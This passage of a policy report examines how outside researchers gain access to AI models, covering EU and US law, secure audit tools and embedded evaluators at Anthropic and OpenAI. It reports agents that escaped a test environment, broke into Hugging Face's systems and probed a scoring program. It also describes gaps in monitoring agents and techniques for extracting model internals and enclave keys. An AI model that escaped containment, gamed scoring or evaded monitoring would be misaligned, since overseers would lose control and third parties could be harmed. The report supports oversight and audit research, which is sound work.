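This reply works well for the promise not to sue, because a company can still take a dishonest tester to court afterwards. It is weaker for protected accounts, because an impostor could get instructions for making a pathogen before the company closes the account. So for the most dangerous topics, review has to come before testing, and some confidentiality is reasonable. This argument hardly applies to tests for bias or copied artwork, where the outputs do little harm in a researcher's hands.

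The other reason is staff time. Anthropic receives thousands of applications a month, sometimes thousands in a week, and says this is why it cannot explain its rejections. Reviewing 3,000 applications a month at ten minutes each would take 500 hours, or about three full-time staff. Longpre and colleagues propose giving much of this work to universities and other partners, which would then bear the cost. Only a fraction of researchers ever lose an account, so hearing appeals should take far less time than screening applications, and workload is a weaker reason for not explaining suspensions.

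### How discretion affects the choice of topic

Programmes influence research partly through the topics they fund. Anthropic pays for safety and alignment work that it considers high priority, so a sociologist studying how Claude affects office workers would probably have to buy queries. OpenAI's list of topics is wider and includes fairness, misuse and effects on society. Google seeks better ways to evaluate models for safety and accuracy, which comes closest to testing audit methods. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that free credits also give researchers only partial control of their work, because the provider can withdraw them.

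Fear of suspension also has a less visible effect, which is to steer researchers away from riskier tests. Longpre and colleagues and others in the field described researchers who chose milder attacks over more dangerous ones, and who tested text rather than images or models that use tools. Many waited to see what happened to those who went first. Much of the work concentrated on Meta's Llama 2, which researchers could run on their own machines without fear of losing an account, and on OpenAI's models, where enforcement was often lax. Some researchers shared sensitive findings only with close contacts, which kept others from checking them.

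These accounts come from informal conversations, which did not establish how many projects changed. Everyone involved had chosen to do safety research, so the sample leaves out people whom the risks had deterred entirely. Llama 2 was also popular because white-box tests need downloadable weights.

Personal connections may also affect who gets access. Researchers had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into the company's programmes, but this is weak evidence of favouritism. Anthropic's exemption for its employees' close collaborators is better evidence because the company states it openly. A researcher who has publicly criticised Anthropic may find it harder to become a close collaborator, even if nobody there means to exclude critics.

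The clearest documented case involving AI concerns copyright. According to Longpre and colleagues, Midjourney updated its terms to threaten people who research copyright claims with account suspension or legal action. The terms also warned that the company would pursue users who cost it money by knowingly infringing someone's intellectual property. Meta's licence for Llama 2 ended the rights of anyone who used the model's outputs in intellectual property litigation. Artists therefore had reason to worry about gathering evidence on whether a model had copied their work.

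In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on the site. In 2023 more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying X because they feared that its owner, Elon Musk, might sue them. AI companies have more control over outside research than these platforms do, because chatbots' answers are private and testers usually need an account to see any.

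## Access required by law

Companies can usually stop giving researchers free credits, but a law can require them to provide access even for studies they don't welcome. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms and search engines, contains the most developed right of this kind. AI-specific laws mostly require developers to give information to officials or hire an auditor.

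### Two routes to platform data

Article 40 of the DSA covers services that the European Commission has designated as very large, meaning they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) puts the number of these services at 28. The research must concern either "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, public health or children, or the measures a company takes against them.

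Researchers who want public data, such as posts anyone can see, apply directly to the company under Article 40(12). No regulator vets them, and both universities and non-profit groups can apply.

To get non-public data under Article 40(4), researchers apply to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. The coordinator in the country where the company has its European base makes the final decision, and for most of these companies that country is Ireland. The European Commission set out the procedure in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), usually called the delegated act, which it adopted in July 2025. The act lists examples of data that researchers can request, including the results of experiments on new features, records of changes to moderation systems, and the data a service uses to personalise recommendations.

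### An application for TikTok data

*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes what happened to one of the first applications, which came from two computer scientists and a lawyer at two Dutch universities. The team wanted to study Romania's 2024 presidential election, in which paid influencers and live streams on TikTok seemed to have given some candidates an unfair boost. They asked for public posts that TikTok's research interface did not reliably supply, and for non-public material, including posts that users had reported and TikTok's internal moderation guidelines.

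They applied through the Dutch coordinator on October 28, 2025, the day the EU's online application portal opened. The Dutch assessment was only advisory, because TikTok's European base is in Ireland. The Irish coordinator, the media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, had 80 working days to decide, and it refused the application on February 19, 2026.

Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven conditions for access. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, and be able to keep the data secure and confidential. The data and the period of access must be necessary and proportionate, and the research must serve the purposes in the DSA. Applicants must also commit to publishing the results free of charge.

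The team failed on five of the seven. They could not prove that they worked at their universities because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority. The regulator also wanted more evidence of their commercial independence and data security, a better justification for the data and time frames, and a clearer account of what they would publish without exposing personal data.

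Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame. They had prepared the application like a request for research funding, but it was a legal procedure that required their universities' lawyers, data-protection officers and security staff. They also applied before the Irish regulator published its guidance. A large university can assemble such a team for its next attempt, but a small non-profit may not be able to.

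If the application had succeeded, the Irish regulator would have sent TikTok a "reasoned request" setting the date and conditions of access. TikTok could then have asked for changes only on the grounds that it did not have the data or that access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, such as trade secrets. It would also have had to propose another way to meet the request. According to the delegated act, commercial considerations do not justify an automatic refusal, but they can justify stricter conditions.

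| Stage | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Regulator decides on the application | 80 working days, or longer with a stated reason |
| Company asks for changes | 15 days |
| Regulator rules on the changes | 15 days |
| Company asks for mediation | 5 working days |
| Both sides agree on a mediator and begin | 20 working days |
| Mediation ends | At most 40 working days |

A company that used every stage of the procedure could delay access by about four months after the regulator's decision. The whole procedure could take nearly eight months, even if the regulator met its deadline. The regulator can shorten it by declining mediation, which is voluntary and does not bind the regulator. Either side can also go to court at any point, which could take much longer.

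Once researchers have access, the company must supply documentation that explains the data and may not restrict their choice of analytical tools. If the regulator requires them to work in a secure computing environment, the environment's operator must show that they will have enough computing power for the project.

### The record so far

Regulators had received 49 applications for data access by May 19, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most were about social media, and some were about AI features. Bruns (2026) reports in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* that none had succeeded by mid-September, citing a lecture by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute.

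Twelve days earlier, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) had written in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. But AlgorithmWatch itself describes only a request, filed in the first week of the new rules, for figures on how many people still visit websites after a search. Vermeulen and Lemoine most likely mistook the request for a grant of access.

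Nearly eleven months without an approval is a poor start, though it doesn't show that the right is unworkable. The first applicants had little guidance, and regulators go through several rounds of questions with researchers before considering approval. Companies publish only superficial catalogues of the data they hold, so researchers have to guess what to ask for. A researcher comparing two services must also file two applications.

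The Commission has done more to enforce the public-data route. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Years On* (2026) gives three grounds: the deceptive design of X's blue checkmarks, its opaque archive of advertisements, and its failure to give researchers access to public data. The Commission has also accepted commitments on researchers' access from the shopping site AliExpress.

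Researchers have also gone to court themselves. In February 2025, less than three weeks before the German election, a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit, public data about the election. X contested the order, and the case continued after the election. A court can act far faster than the vetting procedure, but a company can still delay until the data is much less useful.

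### What ChatGPT's designation opens

On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot to fall under the DSA, according to Schumacher (2026) in *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*. ChatGPT qualified because about 159 million people in the EU use its web search. By mid-October, the Commission had designated no other chatbot in its own right, according to Peers's (2026) updated summary of the law, *Digital Services Act*. The DSA also covers some AI features through the services that contain them, such as Grok in X and AI Overviews in Google Search.

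OpenAI's new duties begin in January 2027, and the Irish regulator will handle applications for the company's data. A decision on an application filed at the start of January would be due around the end of April. If OpenAI used every stage of the procedure, researchers could wait until about September.

Access to public data under the DSA may give researchers little, since most conversations with ChatGPT are private. The DSA does not settle whether ChatGPT's answers to a researcher's own questions count as data "publicly accessible" in its interface. If they do, researchers could claim a legal right to run some black-box tests that OpenAI's terms now restrict.

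Through the vetted route, researchers could request more, such as data on how often users click on the sources ChatGPT cites, or the results of OpenAI's experiments with different ways of choosing those sources. Vermeulen and Lemoine also argue that OpenAI's risk assessment may have to cover the ordinary chat function as a "related system". This interpretation would strengthen the case for requesting data on conversations without a web search, but neither the Commission nor a court has confirmed it.

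None of this clearly entitles a researcher to ChatGPT's weights or training data. A separate part of Article 40 lets regulators, but not researchers, demand an explanation of how a company's algorithms work and how it tests them.

It is also uncertain whether the right covers tests of accountability mechanisms. The DSA requires designated services to pay for a yearly independent audit, but it limits vetted researchers' access to research on systemic risks and the company's measures against them. A researcher could use this access to study whether OpenAI's safeguards work, but might not be able to use it to study how often the company's auditors miss a problem.

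### The AI Act gives access to regulators

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models directly, including those behind services too small for the DSA. It lets the Commission, acting through its AI Office, demand documents from developers. If these are not enough to judge whether a developer is complying, or if the office is investigating a systemic risk, the office can evaluate the model. It may request access through an API or other technical means, including the source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. These powers have applied since August 2, 2026.

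An academic could therefore get much deeper access under the AI Act than under the DSA, but only if the Commission appoints them, and the Commission would choose the question they study. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. Other researchers can send evidence to the office or the panel but cannot require either to act on it. They are entitled only to what developers must publish, chiefly the summaries of training data.

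The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Signing it is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The safety chapter applies to the most capable models and requires signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test them, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes. Signatories are exempt if, for example, the model is no riskier than one already assessed or they search for a qualified evaluator and find none.

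These evaluators must have "appropriate" access, information and time. Under the code, this can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but the code doesn't list what any of the three includes. Charnock and colleagues devised the levels AL1 to AL3 in their earlier paper to fill that gap. Until the AI Office adopts those levels or others, a company can plausibly call a week of black-box queries appropriate, and an evaluator has no agreed minimum to cite.

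Signatories to the code also promise to give an "adequate" number of outside evaluators free access to a model after its release, including access to its chain of thought and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They must publish their criteria for selecting evaluators. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who test responsibly and publish their findings. This promise comes close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed, and it is backed by a regulator.

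But it protects only the evaluators a company accepts, and only for work on systemic risks such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. It would not protect the artist whose accounts Midjourney suspended. A researcher turned down by a company can complain to the AI Office but has no right of appeal, whereas one turned down by the Irish regulator can challenge the decision in court.

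### American laws

None of the main American laws on the most advanced models gives independent researchers a right to examine one.

| Law | Status | Who gains access |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Officials, through incident reports and summaries of risk assessments |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Officials, through incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | Auditors hired by the developer, once a year |
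| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Federal bill introduced July 2026 | Nobody, unless it becomes law |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report how much they involved outside evaluators in assessing a new model. A company that involved none can comply by saying so. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, so officials may learn things that outsiders could not have found.

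SB 53's rules on incident reports are narrow. During an internal test in 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Goyal and colleagues point out that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report this, because the law defines critical incidents mainly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk, and partly excludes what a model does during an evaluation. The law also did not give any outsider the right to investigate.

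New York's RAISE Act similarly requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but they must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Researchers can read the frameworks to see what a company has promised, but they cannot examine its systems to check whether it keeps those promises.

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an outside audit. Starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), each large developer must "annually retain a third party" to check its compliance with the law. The law mainly requires developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, so an auditor could confirm that a company had followed its framework even if the framework was weak. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement that worried people who wrote to NTIA.

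A yearly audit may still deter a company from ignoring its own framework, and neither California nor New York requires anyone outside government to check whether companies follow theirs. But the audit requirement does not let a researcher test whether auditors would notice a breach. Such a test would involve giving the auditors a company file with known breaches planted in it, which the law's audit provisions do not provide for.

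The FRONTIER Act would apply nationally if Congress passed it. Goyal and colleagues note that some federal legislation proposes audits of leading AI companies. An audit requirement would make those companies give the auditors they hire access. Independent researchers would benefit only if Congress also gave them access or required the auditors to publish their evidence.

### Could the right to platform data cover AI models?

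The main advantage of extending Article 40 is that a regulator would decide who gets access. A researcher who had criticised OpenAI would apply to the Irish regulator, and OpenAI could not refuse on the grounds that it disliked the researcher or expected an embarrassing result. The secure environments in the delegated act also suit AI models, because a researcher could send experiments to a model on the company's machines and take away only the results, much as NDIF allows with open models.

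The wording of Article 40 is an obstacle because neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data". In *Regulating a floating signifier*, Annabell (2026) argues that platforms exploit this by narrowing the word to aggregated, anonymised and predefined datasets. Chat logs and past test results are data in the ordinary sense, but a model's answers to 10,000 new prompts do not exist until someone runs the model on them, so a developer could object that it does not have the data. A law meant to cover models would need to explicitly allow researchers to query them, read their activations or retrain them.

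Security is a more serious objection for models than for platforms, where the main danger is to users' privacy. Charnock and colleagues warn that an outsider could use word probabilities to work out a model's size and design, or misuse a version without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. They think measures from other industries, such as temporary accounts and activity logs, can probably contain these risks. That is persuasive for ordinary queries and stored test results, but less so for retraining a very capable model, because the danger may lie in what the researcher learns. A media regulator used to judging privacy plans would also need new expertise to decide whether a study of pathogens was safe.

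The procedure is also slow for products that change so often. Its first stage alone can take 80 working days, or nearly four months, and by then the company may have replaced the model. Lawmakers could reduce the delay by vetting a standing pool of researchers in advance, and they could require companies to keep old versions available.

Confidentiality would make such a right less useful for testing audit methods. Goanta and Iamnitchi expect contracts with platforms to prevent researchers from sharing data with anyone outside the team, including peer reviewers. Other laboratories could not then repeat a test on the same cases, whereas they can with AuditBench's published models. The stronger reason for a legal right is to study how a commercial product behaves in actual use, for instance whether its safeguards fail more often in Polish than in English.

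There is a good case for trying the existing right on ChatGPT before writing a broader one, because the current procedure approved nobody in its first eleven months and extending it could only lengthen the queue. A few well-prepared applications in 2027 would show what the regulator and OpenAI accept as data. The Commission also has an early chance to clarify the law through its six-week consultation on how the DSA has worked, which opened on December 4, 2026. Scott (2026) says in *EU's Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise* that the consultation will consider what part outside groups should play in enforcement.

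## Confidential access through secure tools and evaluators inside companies

People with deep access to a commercial model could leak its weights, its maker's trade secrets or its users' private data. Engineers have tried to reduce these risks with tools that let outsiders test a model or dataset without holding a copy. Since March 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have also let a few evaluators work inside their offices, where the companies can control what information leaves.

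### What could leak

Losing the weights would do the most damage, because a thief could run the model without its safeguards and the company could never get the copy back. Charnock and colleagues point out that remote testers often need credentials that work over the internet. An attacker who stole credentials for deep access might copy the weights, remove safety controls or insert a backdoor. Attackers already target evaluators. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, reported two security incidents of its own in 2026, in one of which attackers stole an API key. That key was for public models, and one that gave access to a model's internals would be far more useful to an attacker.

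A model's answers can reveal trade secrets. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues worked out part of the design of several commercial models from information about their word probabilities. A language model's last step turns a list of internal numbers into one score for every word in its vocabulary. If the list has 2,000 numbers and the vocabulary has 100,000 words, all 100,000 scores depend on the same 2,000 numbers. Someone who collects 3,000 sets of scores will find that only 2,000 are independent and the rest are combinations of those. The number of independent sets gives the model's width, which companies often keep secret.

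Carlini and colleagues spent less than $20 on queries to recover the last layer of two older OpenAI models, up to a change of coordinates. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after the researchers told them about the attack.

The experiment shows that the companies' worry is reasonable, but only a small part of each model leaked. In Llama 3.3, the last layer has about 1 billion of the 70 billion weights, and nobody can run a model from its last layer alone. A company could also offer word probabilities to twenty named researchers under contract instead of to every customer. The changes to the APIs hurt auditors by restricting some of the information that makes grey-box tests cheaper.

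Personal data also needs protection, because details in a conversation can identify people even after the company removes their names. An auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot gives women worse medical advice may need data from thousands of real conversations. But the auditor usually needs only a count or an average, which the company can supply without handing over the conversations.

### Testing without holding a copy

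Shevlane (2022) uses the term "structured access" for arrangements in which a developer keeps control of an AI system and lets others use it only through an interface that limits what they can do. This falls between publishing the weights and sharing nothing. For example, the interface could let a researcher read activations and retrain a private copy of the model, but not download the weights. NDIF already gives researchers this kind of remote access to the internals of open models.

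Structured access protects the company better than it protects the tester. The tester has to trust that the answers come from the right model, and the company sees every question. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators need privacy too, partly because a developer that sees their test questions might train its next model on them.

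PySyft, free software from the non-profit OpenMined, lets researchers study data they never see. Suppose a researcher wants to check the records of a company's hiring tool. The company puts the real records on a server it controls and gives the researcher a fake set with the same columns. The researcher writes and debugs the analysis on the fake records, then submits the code. The company checks that the code would not reveal anyone's details, runs it on the real records, and sends back only the result.

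The company can also add random noise to each result, so that nobody can work out one applicant's record by comparing two queries. If the tool put forward 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women, an error of up to five people in each count would leave the ratio of women to men between 0.67 and 0.73, close enough to the true 0.70 for most purposes. But the same error would make results useless for a group of ten applicants, and small groups are often the ones auditors worry about.

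OpenMined has tried this method with LinkedIn and the video site Dailymotion, as part of a project of the Christchurch Call, an alliance of governments and technology companies. The pilots let outside researchers study recommendation systems. The method works best for researchers who already know what to compute, and is much less useful to those who need to browse the data, as Thiel did with LAION's links. Researchers also have to trust the company to load the right records, and a company that reviews code before running it can turn down an awkward question.

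### Enclaves that prove which program ran

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer chip that keeps its contents encrypted, so even the machine's owner should not be able to read them. It can protect both an auditor's questions and a company's model weights.

The auditor and the company first agree on a program that puts the auditor's questions to the model and releases only the score. The enclave loads the program, and the chip computes a short fingerprint of it, which it signs with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Each side checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the agreed program. If both checks pass, the company sends its weights and the auditor sends the questions, both encrypted. The enclave decrypts them, runs the test and releases the score.

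Enclaves add little to running time. In 2024, Zhu, Yin and colleagues tested Nvidia's H100 processor with its enclave features on, running language models with up to 70 billion parameters. The slowdown was under 7% for most typical queries and close to zero for the largest model, because most of the delay comes from moving encrypted data on and off the processor. A ten-hour test would therefore take at most about 40 minutes longer. OpenMined has also tried enclaves with Anthropic and the UK's AI institute, using a small public model as a stand-in for a commercial one.

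The weak point is physical security. In October 2025, academic researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract secret keys from recent Intel and AMD server chips. Someone with those keys could forge the signed fingerprints. The attack requires physical access to the machine, so a company could still use it to deceive an auditor if the machine is in the company's own building. Both sides would be safer using a data centre that neither controls.

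### Proofs that a test was run

Zero-knowledge proofs let a company show that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it, and without requiring anyone to trust a chip. The company first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its weights, which hides the weights but prevents the company from switching to others later. The auditor sends a question, and the company returns the model's answer with a proof that the fingerprinted weights produced it. To make the proof, the company's software turns the model's calculation into a very large set of equations. The auditor, or anyone else with the proof, can check it by testing random combinations of these equations, without seeing the weights. A false answer would almost certainly fail.

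Making the proofs takes a lot of computation. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in 2024 that their system, zkLLM, could prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model in just under 15 minutes. The run normally takes less than a second, so the proof takes around a thousand times as long or more. At that rate, one machine would need 100 days to make the proofs for a fairness audit of 9,600 queries. For a model with a trillion parameters, one proof would take about 19 hours if proof time grew in proportion to model size. In 2025, Qu and colleagues cut the proof time for GPT-2, which is about a hundredth the size of the model Sun's team used, to under 25 seconds.

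For now, enclaves are far more practical for large models. Proofs could still be useful for spot checks. An auditor could pick 20 of the 9,600 answers at random and ask for proofs of those. If the company had faked 10% of its answers, the auditor would have about an 88% chance of picking at least one fake. In the basic version, however, the company sees the auditor's questions.

Neither technique shows that the tested weights are the ones customers use, unless the company also runs its public service in enclaves or provides proofs for some of its public answers. The techniques also can't improve the test itself, so an enclave will certify the result of a bad audit.

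### The first evaluators inside companies

These tools suit tests that someone can write down in advance, but they don't let a tester ask an engineer why nobody responded to an alarm. AI companies increasingly use their own models as agents that write code and run experiments, often before releasing those models. The risk from these agents depends on what staff allow them to do, how well staff monitor them, and what happens when the monitoring system flags something. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who has the same kind of access to systems, staff and documents as an employee, can investigate all of this.

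In the first pilot, in March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. The test uncovered several previously unknown vulnerabilities. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR described one of them as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This is good evidence that working inside a company helps evaluators find vulnerabilities, though it comes from one person's work on one system.

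A more urgent case followed in the summer, after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. After agreeing on seven questions with OpenAI, three researchers from METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, went to the company to investigate the agents' behaviour. They planned to spend two days there but needed six because early drafts of their report showed gaps in the data. OpenAI agreed to further visits.

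The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and 1.2 million entries from the message boards that the agents used. At ten seconds per entry, three people working full-time would have needed more than six months to read the entries alone. The researchers gave much of the reading to other AI agents, which were often unreliable and used about $400,000 in API credits. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues estimate that some entire audits cost that much. The researchers concluded that one of the main motivations of the agents they were studying was to find out how the test's scoring program worked. But they could not query the model involved or inspect OpenAI's infrastructure data directly, so they had to rely partly on what the company gave them.

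METR and Redwood also spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards, when the work began. OpenAI now says it monitors all such runs for its most capable models. Outsiders querying a finished model could not have noticed that gap.

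### The September pledges

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). He presented this as the key step in verifying any agreement to slow AI development. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge on September 12. The heads of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also expressed support.

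Within a week, the AI Evaluator Forum, which publishes standards for outside evaluations, responded with an open letter. More than 100 people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Joy Buolamwini. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets five conditions for a credible arrangement:

1. Evaluators are independent of the company, control what they write, and take no payment that depends on their findings.
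2. Companies admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them disclose where they disagree.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. Companies may redact only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.
4. Companies do not retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have funding that would survive a dispute.
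5. Evaluators have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

The letter leaves open how an assessment should run from day to day. Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research centre GovAI, break this down into seven choices:

| Choice | Main options | What they recommend |
|---|---|---|
| What to examine | Monitoring of internal agents; limits on what agents can do; model alignment | At least these three |
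| Sources of information | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with access equal to that of comparable employees |
| Length | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous |
| Timing | When the company chooses, at regular intervals, after certain events, or unannounced | Regular reviews where continuous ones are not yet possible; extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| Terms | Access rights, security, independence, legal protection | Agreement on all four before work starts |
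| Publication | Nothing, a notice that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Unresolved concerns | No procedure, or referral to a senior employee, the board or a government body | A senior employee, then the board; later also government |

The recommendation to use systems, staff and documents together is sound, because each can expose errors in the others. An evaluator might read in a document that staff review every alert within an hour, find in the logs that many alerts waited for days, and then have an engineer explain that the team had lost half its members.

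Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous assessments because companies' internal systems change so quickly that a three-week review is soon outdated. A permanent presence also makes it harder for a company to tidy up before a visit. But evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for years may become reluctant to criticise them. Rotating the evaluators would help, although there are few qualified replacements and each newcomer would have to learn the company's systems. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the evaluators' co-workers based elsewhere review the findings from time to time.

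### What companies fear from evaluators in the building

Working on site reduces the risk of theft over the internet, because evaluators can use the company's laptops on the company's network. But it also makes them more likely to learn things unrelated to their task, for instance by overhearing a conversation about the next model.

Other industries have dealt with similar problems. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at every power plant, and the European Central Bank's inspectors work in lockable rooms with read-only access to a bank's systems. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking a job at a bank they have supervised. Charnock and colleagues argue that, with rules like these, evaluators could be less likely than a company's own employees to carry secrets to a competitor, since employees may be free to change jobs at once. The argument is persuasive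 for secrets a person remembers, and logs and company-owned devices can limit what the person copies. However, the nuclear and bank inspectors have legal powers and public funding, which METR lacks.

Companies also risk lawsuits and bad publicity over what evaluators find. An American court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a plaintiff might demand an evaluator's notes in the same way. As long as assessments are voluntary, a company that admits evaluators takes on a risk that a more secretive competitor avoids. Companies can fairly object to this, but it is a better argument for requiring every large developer to admit evaluators than for keeping evaluators out.

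### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Instead, evaluators would examine the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

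Six METR employees received desks and company equipment at Anthropic. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that they can publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It gives METR's main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic used its right to redact to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether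 METR's findings depended on them. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which is much better than not knowing that anything is missing. But they can't judge the evidence for themselves, and a second opinion would have been useful here. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to put it together.

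Gyges objects that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic, because it is too small, too close to the company and can stay only as long as Anthropic wants it there. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. The objection that Anthropic can end the arrangement is hard to answer, but METR's published work gives some reassurance about its closeness to the company. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies provide access and free use of their models, and in October it called an Anthropic risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also judged in that review that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which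 outsiders learned only because METR had seen examples withheld from the public version.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In late September, OpenAI set out plans asking safety assessors to examine "safety cases", which are structured arguments that the company is managing a risk adequately (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Each case consists of specific claims that assessors can test against evidence, and it must state its assumptions and any remaining risk. This gives assessors a definite standard to audit against, although OpenAI writes the claims. The company would get time to fix problems before publication and could ask for redactions.

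In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, which it names in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms, and some of the assessors have published their own accounts.

| Assessor | What it examines | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two public reports; six people for four months |
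| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no results on internal-only models |

These terms are less generous than Altman's pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read the models' unedited reasoning, selected tests and many past transcripts. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce takes no payment and will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

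Evaluators' access to employees is also limited. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to staff and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's evaluators can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If another employee approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. They can publish what they learn from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. These rules would probably make an engineer hesitate to contradict a manager.

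OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. That is a reasonable defence of a pilot, and Transluce has agreed to follow up with a broader assessment in early 2027. But the early signs are mixed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) promised to cover training, evaluations and internal use, but on December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quoted Apollo's Alex Meinke as saying that OpenAI treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo can say this publicly because it insisted on the right to explain the limits on its work.

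### The dispute over publication

Both companies publicly promised that evaluators would control their own reports. Amodei said they should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence". *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) reports that both privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. The companies reportedly feared that findings could reveal trade secrets and that evaluators could take what they learned to rivals. The two sides discussed having employees watch evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

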